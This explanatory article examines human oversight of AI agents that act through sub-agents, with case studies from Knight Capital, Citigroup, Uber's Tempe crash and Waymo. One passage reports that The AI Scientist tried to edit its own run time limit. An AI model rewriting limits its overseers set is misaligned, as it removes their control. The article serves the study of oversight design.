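# Human oversight of AI agents that act through intermediaries or delegated systems

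## Who oversees what when an agent acts through other systems

Human oversight is the supervision of an automated system by a person who can change what the system does or limit its effects. Engineers and psychologists studied it in control rooms and cockpits long before lawmakers adopted it as a safeguard for AI. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in several steps instead of only answering. Agents are harder to oversee because they act through other systems when they run commands, load web pages, log in to accounts in their user's name and hand parts of the work to other agents. The person responsible for the result depends on what those systems display and how fast they run.

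For example, a user might ask an agent to book a return flight to Lisbon with a checked bag for under 300 euros. The user is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent she asks is an orchestrator, which divides the task and passes the booking to a sub-agent, an agent that receives its part of the task from another agent and reports back to it. The sub-agent makes tool calls, which are single actions through other software, such as loading the airline's page or pressing the payment button. The airline's system then issues a ticket on the airline's terms.

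| Link | Who decides | Who sees | Who can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to orchestrator | The user sets the goal; the orchestrator settles whatever she left open | The user sees her own request and perhaps a plan | The user, at no cost |
| Orchestrator to sub-agent | The orchestrator words the instructions; the sub-agent picks the flight and fare | The orchestrator receives a report; the user sees a summary of that report | The user or the orchestrator, by stopping the run before payment |
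| Sub-agent to airline website | The sub-agent presses the button; the airline sets price and conditions | The sub-agent receives the full fare page; the user sees it only if the interface shows her a copy | The airline, if its fare rules allow |

At the last link, the user cannot reverse the purchase herself, and the airline, which can, does not know what she wanted. The word "user" is also ambiguous here. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, human or AI. By this definition, the sub-agent's user is the orchestrator. If the sub-agent's developer has it ask its user for confirmation before paying, the orchestrator may confirm the purchase without the person who pays being told.

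### Before, during and after the action

Human oversight commonly takes three forms. With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person approves it. The payment page stays open until the user answers an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a watching person intervenes, so the user follows the booking on her screen and can press stop. In after-the-fact review, a person checks what the system did by reading the trace (the record of steps, reasons and screenshots in the agent's interface) or an audit log (a record for establishing what the system did and on whose authority). Products mix these designs, and makers of coding agents in particular have had to decide which actions should require a prompt.

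Baum, Kiener and colleagues argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) that all three places for oversight have a structural problem with agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approves each reply, she loses most of the benefit of delegating. If she looks only at overall patterns, she learns of a breach of confidence after the agent has sent the letter. They propose adding a fourth place for oversight, before the agent starts, where the principal writes down rules, constraints and values, along with the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. The principal then revises these after each run.

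*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, uses the term "steering" for the similar work of setting limits and giving guidance in advance. For the flight, steering might mean a spending cap and a rule against non-refundable fares. This helps with errors the user can foresee. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, researchers argued over how much to spell out. A sparse prompt left the agent to guess at the method, while writing a full one meant doing a good part of the scientific work in advance. Steering moves effort from the middle of the task to its start, and it is not obvious that it reduces the total effort.

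The human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control describes the job left for a person who stops operating a process and instead supervises an automatic system that operates it. Baum and colleagues summarise the supervisor's five functions as planning the task, teaching the plan to the computer, monitoring the automatic action, intervening when necessary, and learning from the run what to do better next time. They argue that more automation makes monitoring less feasible, so the useful work shifts towards planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards.

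A chain of agents weakens the teaching function too. Sheridan's supervisor instructs the machine that does the work, but the traveller instructs only the orchestrator, which writes its own instructions for the sub-agent. If the orchestrator omits "with a checked bag", the sub-agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still buy the wrong ticket.

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts for a principal and knows more than the principal about what it did and which alternatives it passed over. The principal usually relies on a list of authorised actions, on reports, and on constraints that make deviations detectable. The economic theory also assumes that the agent has its own interests, which the principal can bring into line through incentives. Baum and colleagues replace that assumption for AI with misalignment and behavioural drift, but the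 information gap remains.

The gap can do damage without any ill will. Suppose the fare page offered a ticket at 240 euros without a bag and another at 265 euros with a bag and a refund. The sub-agent reports the cheaper fare, the orchestrator condenses the report, and the user approves 240 euros without learning that the second fare existed. Her evidence comes from the systems she is supposed to check. A manager with doubts about an employee can ask whether the employee understands why the bag matters. But Baum and colleagues doubt that conversation will reliably correct an AI agent's dispositions, and Passi and Singh warn that a model's explanations of its own steps are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

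### What an overseer needs

Putting a person at one of these points does not ensure that she can do anything useful there. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and defines an overseer as effective in this role if and only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, for instance by stopping the system or overriding its output.
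- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her decision situation, including what the system is doing, what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any course open to her and follow through. Severe lack of sleep can defeat this condition, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting duty or motive gets in the way.

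Controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a dead stop button, do not give an overseer causal power. Sterz and colleagues call them pseudo-options. A less obvious example is a limit that the supervised system can rewrite, which gives the overseer very little control. Passi and Singh describe a case from The AI Scientist, an automated research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When experiments exceeded the time limit that the experimenters had set for each run, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit.

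Passi and Singh list four components of their own: users need adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. The first two together roughly make up epistemic access. Separating them is useful because a person can have either without the other. In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group, and the answer passed because that fly happened to be close to the average. The researchers found the fault only when they read how the agent had worked, and they recognised it because they knew how their field does the calculation. A layman reading the same trace would have seen what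 the agent did but lacked the knowledge to recognise the fault.

More observation does not automatically help, either. Passi and Singh cite a study of Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs four specialised agents. When asked to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east where American presidents were born, the five agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a log of 7,230 words.

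Passi and Singh's control and intervention component corresponds to Sterz and colleagues' causal power, but it explicitly includes timeliness. Sterz and colleagues instead treat time pressure as something that erodes epistemic access and, in extreme cases, causal power. The explicit version seems better for agents, since a working stop button doesn't help once the ticket is bought. Two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, self-control and fitting intentions, have no counterpart among Passi and Singh's four components. Passi and Singh address related concerns by requiring the employer to provide time, training and authority. But if a reviewer's bonus depends on how many bookings she clears, no interface will remove that incentive, and only the fitting-intentions condition covers it.

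Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so a person who could not see the fare conditions, or could not act on them, was not morally responsible for the purchase, even if the organisation had named her as the overseer. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for failures that others shaped.

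Neither work measures how often overseers succeed. Sterz and colleagues offer a conceptual analysis that leaves open how fully each condition must be met in a given setting. Passi and Singh draw their cases from one laboratory, whose researchers mostly examined agents' outputs and logs after a run instead of watching live, so Passi and Singh's account of after-the-fact review has firmer support than their account of live monitoring.

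### The chance of preventing a harmful action

The conditions are easier to compare as stages that a single harmful action must pass through before a person can prevent it. The interface has to show the action, the person has to notice that it is harmful, she has to answer in time, and her answer has to work. The chance of prevention is then a product of conditional probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier stages succeeded:

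P(prevented) = P(shown) × P(noticed if shown) × P(answered in time if noticed) × P(answer works if in time)

If the four stages have invented values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, their product is 0.324. The person would then stop fewer than a third of harmful actions, even though each stage succeeds at least half the time.

The product can never exceed its smallest factor. Suppose the sub-agent pays within a second of choosing a fare, so that the chance of answering in time is 0.01. With the other values unchanged, the chance of prevention is about 0.004. Even if the display, the user and the stop button all worked perfectly, it would rise only to 0.01, and only a slower payment could raise it further. In the first example, improving the chance of noticing helps more than improving the display. Raising the chance that the action is shown from 0.9 to 1 increases the result from 0.32 to 0.36, while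 raising the chance of noticing from 0.5 to 0.75 increases it to 0.49.

The factors also affect each other. A designer who puts every tool call on the screen may raise the first factor to 1 while the added detail cuts the second from 0.5 to 0.2, and the result drops to 0.14. This is why Passi and Singh advise showing people the cues they can act on and leaving out much of the rest. Adding a second reviewer also has a limited effect. She may notice what her colleague missed, but if both look at the same summary, neither can notice what it omits.

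In after-the-fact review, the last factor is usually decisive. A reviewer with plenty of time may well find the missing bag in the trace, but if the fare is non-refundable, the finding can only help with the next booking.

### Why people miss what is in front of them

Designers can check their own system to find out whether the screen shows the action, how long the payment is held, and whether the stop button works. But the chance that an overseer will notice a problem depends on the person, and decades of research on older automation suggest that designers tend to overestimate it.

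*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how, in process plants and on flight decks, designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave operators with whatever the designers could not work out how to automate. Much of what is left is monitoring, which people do badly. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person can maintain effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not fix this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

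Taking over is also hard. Manual skill fades without use, and an operator who has only been watching has no current picture of the process. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Operators take over when something unusual is wrong, so they need more skill than average at a time when they have less. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, those that rarely need a human, may need the greatest investment in training.

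Bainbridge's argument about speed applies most directly to agents. If a computer decides faster than a person, weighing more dimensions with more exact criteria, the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The person can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what basis the person should judge. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. That conclusion is too strong for some delegated work. A traveller who sees the full fare conditions can tell whether a flight suits her without repeating the search. The conclusion fits the fruit-fly analysis much better, because the number there looked acceptable but came from the wrong procedure.

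People fail at monitoring partly because nothing happens, as with Bainbridge's operator, and partly because the machine is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough independent checking. It causes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem the system did not flag, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice. Complacency is a related lapse in checking that appears when other tasks compete for attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments on both and traced them to overlapping processes of attention. The review found both in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

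That result is discouraging for anyone who plans to solve the problem with a warning banner or an annual course, though it may be slightly too pessimistic. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system errors during training became better at spotting those errors later, and cases where operators did catch a machine's mistakes. They also describe a remedy in which the person forms her own view before she sees the system's output. This seems to reduce the influence of the system's answer, though people like such systems less. It suits a judge reviewing a case file better than a traveller who delegated the search to avoid doing it herself.

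People searching images also do markedly worse when their target seldom appears, as *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reported. A later paper on mammography, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, says that the miss rate in an artificial baggage-screening task rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe put the miss rate at 30 to 40% for targets that appear on only 1 or 2% of trials. Searchers stop looking too soon, or become less willing to accept that a doubtful item is a target. Some misses happen because searchers press "absent" out of habit.

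Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the caseload. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer. According to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a trade-press summary, the miss rate was 30% in ordinary practice and 12% in the later session.

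These experiments used images, so applying them to agents needs some care. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes visual search, where the picture stays until the viewer moves on, from vigilance tasks, where the signal is brief. An approval prompt that stays on screen until someone answers resembles visual search, such as reading a mammogram. A live trace that scrolls past is closer to monitoring Bainbridge's control panel, so her half-hour limit on sustained attention is more relevant there.

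The effect is also hard to remove. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list remedies that failed, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image the searcher had not yet looked at. Their own remedy, which worked, was to add displays that revealed the answer afterwards. They had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls in two rounds, with a T in 10% of the displays, and added 50 of these extra displays to one round. For 50 students, the added displays all contained a T and were scattered through the round, while for the other 52 they came in a single block halfway through and only half contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets than in the round without added displays. But in a second experiment with two kinds of target, the gain for each kind depended on how often the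 added displays contained it. If this result carries over to approval prompts, a company that plants fake file deletions among them will get reviewers who are better at catching deletions, but it should not expect them to catch more wrong fares.

A more reliable agent is still no worse overall. In the baggage figures, targets became fifty times rarer while the miss rate rose four-fold, so the number of missed targets fell to about a twelfth. But the chance of noticing an error falls as the agent improves, so a designer cannot measure it once and rely on the result. A reviewer who caught most errors in a trial full of them will probably catch a smaller share once the agent is in daily use.

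## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading system faster than its staff

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The software was an ordinary program, not an AI agent, but it acted on other people's instructions faster than anyone could follow. Knight supervised it with a human on the loop, meaning that it kept trading unless someone stepped in. Much of the research on monitoring concerns people who fail to notice a problem, but Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, and the trading still went on for about 45 minutes.

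The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order with which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, so this is the regulator's account, though the firm chose not to contest it.

The chain of delegation began with small investors, whose brokers passed their orders to Knight. AP (2013) reported that Knight handled orders from large brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade. Inside Knight, an order went through a customer interface and an order management system to a router called SMARS, which decided how to fill it, often by splitting it. Knight called the incoming order the parent order and the pieces that SMARS sent to exchanges child orders. Like the sub-agent that buys the airline ticket, SMARS received an instruction from another system and took the action that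 was hard to reverse.

### One server out of eight

The fault began with a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on the router's servers. Originally, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the function once the order was full. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, the function could still start, but it would no longer stop when an order was full.

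In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new programme for retail orders at the New York Stock Exchange, due to begin on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

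When the market opened, the same flag therefore started the new code on seven servers, where it worked correctly, and Power Peg on the eighth.

Suppose an investor wanted 500 shares and the router sent child orders for 100 shares each. A working router would stop after five orders. The eighth server would keep sending them in rapid sequence, because the part of Knight's system that recorded when parent orders were filled did not pass this information to the router.

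While processing 212 customer orders, the router's defective code sent millions of child orders, which resulted in over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or almost 19,000 trades per customer order. By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. The customers' orders had been filled long before, and the loss fell on Knight, the intermediary.

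### What the staff saw and did

Four million executions in 45 minutes is an average of about 1,480 per second. The table compares this rate with plausible human delays. For simplicity, it assumes that trades, positions and losses all grew at an even rate, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got rid of the shares.

| Human delay | Executions | Unwanted positions | Share of the final loss |
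|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a button when a light comes on (0.25 seconds) | 370 | $0.6 million | $43,000 |
| Reading and understanding a line on a monitor (10 seconds) | 15,000 | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| Talking it over with a colleague (5 minutes) | 444,000 | $740 million | $51 million |
| The actual event (45 minutes) | 4 million | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

A person working without a break would need 46 days to review every trade at a rate of one per second. Nobody could have supervised the trades one by one, but staff could in principle have stopped the whole router with a single decision.

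From about 8:01 a.m. until trading opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 automatic emails that referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The same installation mistake had triggered them, through a separate set of orders for pre-market trading. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to diagnose the problem.

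Knight's main monitoring tool, PMON, displayed positions after trades were made. It raised no automatic alarms and did not show the limits for each account, so the person watching had to remember them. It also lagged when volumes were high, which made its reports inaccurate on the morning of the failure. PMON did show the unwanted shares piling up in an account for trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer order. Because this account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones came from.

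That account had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate in the table, the router would have exceeded it in less than a second. But neither the limit nor PMON was connected to the router, so exceeding the limit had no effect.

Knight's technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been working. The SEC does not record their reasoning, but undoing the latest change is a common first response when software fails just after an update. The fault came from the new code being missing, so removing it made things worse. Flagged orders kept arriving, and the flag now started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

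In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff lacked epistemic access, which includes knowing which action would reduce the risk. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked even if they had not diagnosed the fault. But it would also have cut off legitimate customers from a system that handled about 1% or more of trading in US-listed shares, a hard decision for a technician with no instructions. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedures for such incidents and said its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

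### Limits that act before an order leaves

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident less than two years earlier. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that introduced Rule 15c3-5, describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the firm took two minutes to detect the problem, the algorithm would enter 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that effective financial controls in fast markets must be automatic and work before an order reaches the exchange.

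The rule's text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject two kinds of order:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- orders that look erroneous, because their price or size is outside appropriate limits or because they seem to duplicate earlier orders.

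When the SEC consulted on the rule, one commenter suggested counting only completed trades towards the threshold. The SEC refused because rapid orders can quickly build up exposure, but it let brokers discount orders that were unlikely to be executed. The broker must also keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled them would be policing itself. This requirement prevents the weakness in The AI Scientist, where the supervised system could edit its own time limit.

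Under the rule, people still set the thresholds, based on a customer's finances and trading patterns, and review the controls at least once a year. But they make these judgements in advance, when they have time to think. Baum and colleagues recommend much the same for AI agents, except that under the rule a machine enforces what people decided. In the formula for preventing a harmful action, an automatic limit removes the need for a person to notice the harm and respond in time, but it works only if the harm crosses the threshold.

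Rule 15c3-5 already applied to Knight in August 2012. The firm had several controls against erroneous orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, so they passed. The error arose at the last link, where the firm had no adequate check. Comparing the orders entering the router with those leaving it could have revealed the fault. A price cap covered some child orders, but not those whose parent orders had arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction, as these 212 were.

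Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. According to the SEC, the review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but did not check whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. When the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, its first under the rule, the head of its market abuse unit said brokers must check this for every component.

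A working limit would have greatly reduced the loss. Even if Knight had allowed $100 million of unexplained positions, fifty times the account's limit, the router would have reached that amount in about 41 seconds at its average rate. If losses had grown in proportion to positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

### What the limits catch and miss

An error at Citigroup's London trading firm on 2 May 2022 tested such limits under British rules. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a trader meant to sell shares worth $58 million but typed the amount into the field for the number of units. The system created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

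Traders at the firm could override its soft blocks but not its hard blocks. A pop-up window listed 711 warnings of both kinds but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader overrode all the soft ones. The hard blocks and other controls stopped $255 billion of the basket. The rest went to an algorithm that spread the sale over the day, and other automatic controls suspended $163 billion of orders while it ran. Together, these controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the basket. The algorithm still sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader had intended, and the firm lost $48 million.

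The gaps came from the choice of limits. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the firm's other UK regulator, says that the London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket, although its New York counterpart did. The hard limit for a single stock was $2 billion. Citigroup later reduced it to $250 million, which is still more than four times the value of the whole basket the trader meant to sell. A limit has to allow the largest legitimate trade, so it will also let through any mistake smaller than that.

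Live supervision did worse. One team failed to react to 284 alerts, and another team's system filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The trader discovered the mistake and cancelled the remaining orders 14 minutes after placing them. This stopped the harm only because the algorithm was working slowly through a day-long schedule. At Knight's average rate, it would have made more than a million trades in those 14 minutes.

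Tightening a limit can also block legitimate orders. Two identical orders may be a malfunction, or the customer may want twice as many shares. *Market Access Controls*, guidance from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, describes the difficulty of blocking erroneous or duplicate orders without unduly inhibiting trading. Firms also weaken their own limits. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a list of examination findings, includes thresholds that were unreasonable for the firm's business, order types that firms had excluded from their checks, and inadequate procedures for restoring limits after temporary increases.

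A capital threshold also measures only the broker's potential losses, but Knight's trades moved prices for other investors, giving some worse prices than they otherwise would have got and others better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the trading volume while the price moved by over 10%. FINRA recommends separate checks on market impact for this reason.

Even so, automatic limits suit trading unusually well. An order states a quantity and usually a price (otherwise the market supplies one), so a program can calculate the possible exposure before the order goes out and add it to the exposure from earlier orders. If the program wrongly rejects an order, the customer may miss a good price but can usually send the order again.

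Many actions of AI agents have no such number. A spending cap would stop an agent from buying a 3,000-euro flight, but not the 240-euro ticket without the checked bag. A cap on the number of deleted files would limit a runaway process, but the first file deleted could be the one that matters. In trading, too, manipulation can consist of orders that are each within every limit, and the SEC allows brokers to look for it after the trades.

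## Automated cars: the safety driver and the remote assistant

Cars have automatic limits too. An emergency braking system can stop a car that is about to hit something without waiting for the driver to react. The Volvo SUV that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 left the factory with such a system. But Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was using the car to test its own self-driving software, and Volvo's braking system was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber relied on the woman in the driver's seat to intervene in an emergency.

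She was a safety driver, a human on the loop who has to notice without being prompted that the car is about to make a mistake. Companies that run cars with nobody behind the wheel employ remote assistants, who work in an office and answer questions the cars send them. A safety driver can fail by not looking, but a remote assistant can give the wrong answer even when paying attention.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

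The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and cameras. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a 49-year-old woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console.

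| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
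| 2.6 | Bicycle, standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
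| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the driver braked 0.7 seconds later.

The changing classes mattered because the software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. Whenever it changed the class, it discarded those positions and treated the object as new. It therefore tracked a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of unrelated objects that were standing still or moving along the next lane. The software could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it kept classing that person as a pedestrian, and it never classed her as one.

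Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software could check the hazard and calculate another path, or the driver could take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the software would brake hard only if its maximum permitted braking could prevent the collision, not just make it less severe. The car was about 12 feet from the pedestrian when the alarm sounded.

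An earlier alarm might not have helped much, because the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the crash in Tempe. About 19 minutes earlier, the software had warned the driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. The design therefore depended on the driver seeing the danger before the software detected it.

The NTSB found that the safety driver had a clear view and enough street lighting to see the pedestrian. When the system first detected the pedestrian, the car was still leaving a curve, and even an attentive driver might not have looked in that direction. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact, and a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds could have stopped in time. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and begin to respond.

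But this driver was looking down towards the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in about the last three minutes. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, long enough to miss the whole 1.9-second opportunity.

Volvo later simulated what its own system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. Even if the driver had not reacted, the car would have missed the pedestrian in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. But when the British organisation Thatcham Research tested a real car with a dummy, the system either avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed of impact.

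Uber and Volvo had considered their two systems incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no priority rule for competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked out a priority rule with Volvo so both systems could run together. It also removed the one-second delay.

### The driver's lapse and the company's supervision

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and lack of measures against their complacency. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

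This seems fair as an account of that evening. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, had trained the driver to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and had sent her around this route 73 times with the software driving. But the company's failings matter more for preventing another crash. The investigators described her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, so replacing one driver would not have solved the problem.

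Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 other operators breaking its phone rule and dismissed nine of them. It found them through video from driver-facing cameras, but managers checked these recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

When the safety driver began training, each test car carried two people. The driver watched the road while the passenger noted unusual events on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber simplified the note-taking with a tablet, gave both jobs to the driver and used the freed staff to run more cars. The NTSB objected that the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a second person who might spot a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties. Parasuraman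 and Manzey found automation bias in teams too, so a second person does not guarantee vigilance, but a colleague's presence does make it much harder for a driver to stream a television show.

The arrangement usually worked. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Company records from September 2016 to March 2018 list 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode, 33 of which involved another vehicle hitting the test car. But a record like that makes the safety driver's job harder, because people look less carefully for problems they rarely see.

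When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car again. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift and installed a camera to monitor the driver's attention. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the people in the car and sent a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that the second operator and the camera "begin" to address the problem, but it was judging the design, not measuring its effect.

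If that camera had been in the Tempe car and had sounded an alert after three seconds, the driver would have heard it about three seconds before impact, with roughly one second left to start braking. The camera might have been more useful earlier in the shift. On the first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road, and an immediate report could have led a supervisor to stop the drive.

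This kind of camera measures where a driver's eyes point, but a driver can look at the road without taking anything in. It still targets a common failure. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation helped cause two crashes of privately owned cars, in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. Those cars could steer and adjust to traffic but needed constant supervision. After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that six manufacturers develop better ways to sense a driver's engagement, and most responded with plans.

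### How a car asks for help

With remote assistance, nobody has to watch the vehicle constantly. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven operators of automated vehicles how they use it. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compared its assistants to the dispatchers who give information to human truck drivers. Waymo, which operates more than 3,000 robotaxis in six American cities, rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's assistants do not follow any car.

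Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and its letter to the senator describe the exchange as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an odd arrangement of traffic cones, and sends a question. It may ask even when it could confidently proceed. The assistant gives advice only when a car requests it.
2. Waymo's system matches the car with a free assistant who holds a certificate for that type of request.
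3. The assistant sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the car has detected. She can also rewind the video.
4. She answers the question, for instance by confirming which lane the cones close. In harder cases, she can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.
5. The car evaluates the advice and can follow, delay or reject it. It controls the driving throughout, and Waymo says that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers.
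6. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for a request from another car.

A remote assistant takes seconds, on average, to answer a car's request. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way transmission delay of about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. About 70 assistants are on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars in the fleet. Nobody could act as a safety driver for 43 cars, but an assistant can serve that many if only a few need help at once.

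The remote assistant has little direct control over the car. Waymo's assistants cannot steer or brake. One tool lets specially trained staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training. When police needed to move a Waymo car during a shooting in Austin, Texas, an officer had to do it in person. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reported that he needed about 30 seconds to get in and nearly a minute more to disengage the system and drive the car into a garage.

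Remote assistants do not help the car avoid a collision. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car braked but still struck a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote assistant called emergency services after the impact and later gave the car directions to the kerb.

Remote assistance works only if the car requests help at the right moment. Uber's car in Tempe repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian for over four seconds, but it was not designed to respond to this uncertainty by requesting help or issuing a warning. Even if it had requested help, an assistant who needed several seconds to reply would have been too late. Remote assistance suits problems that a car can detect while it is stopped or can still stop safely.

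### A wrong answer in Austin

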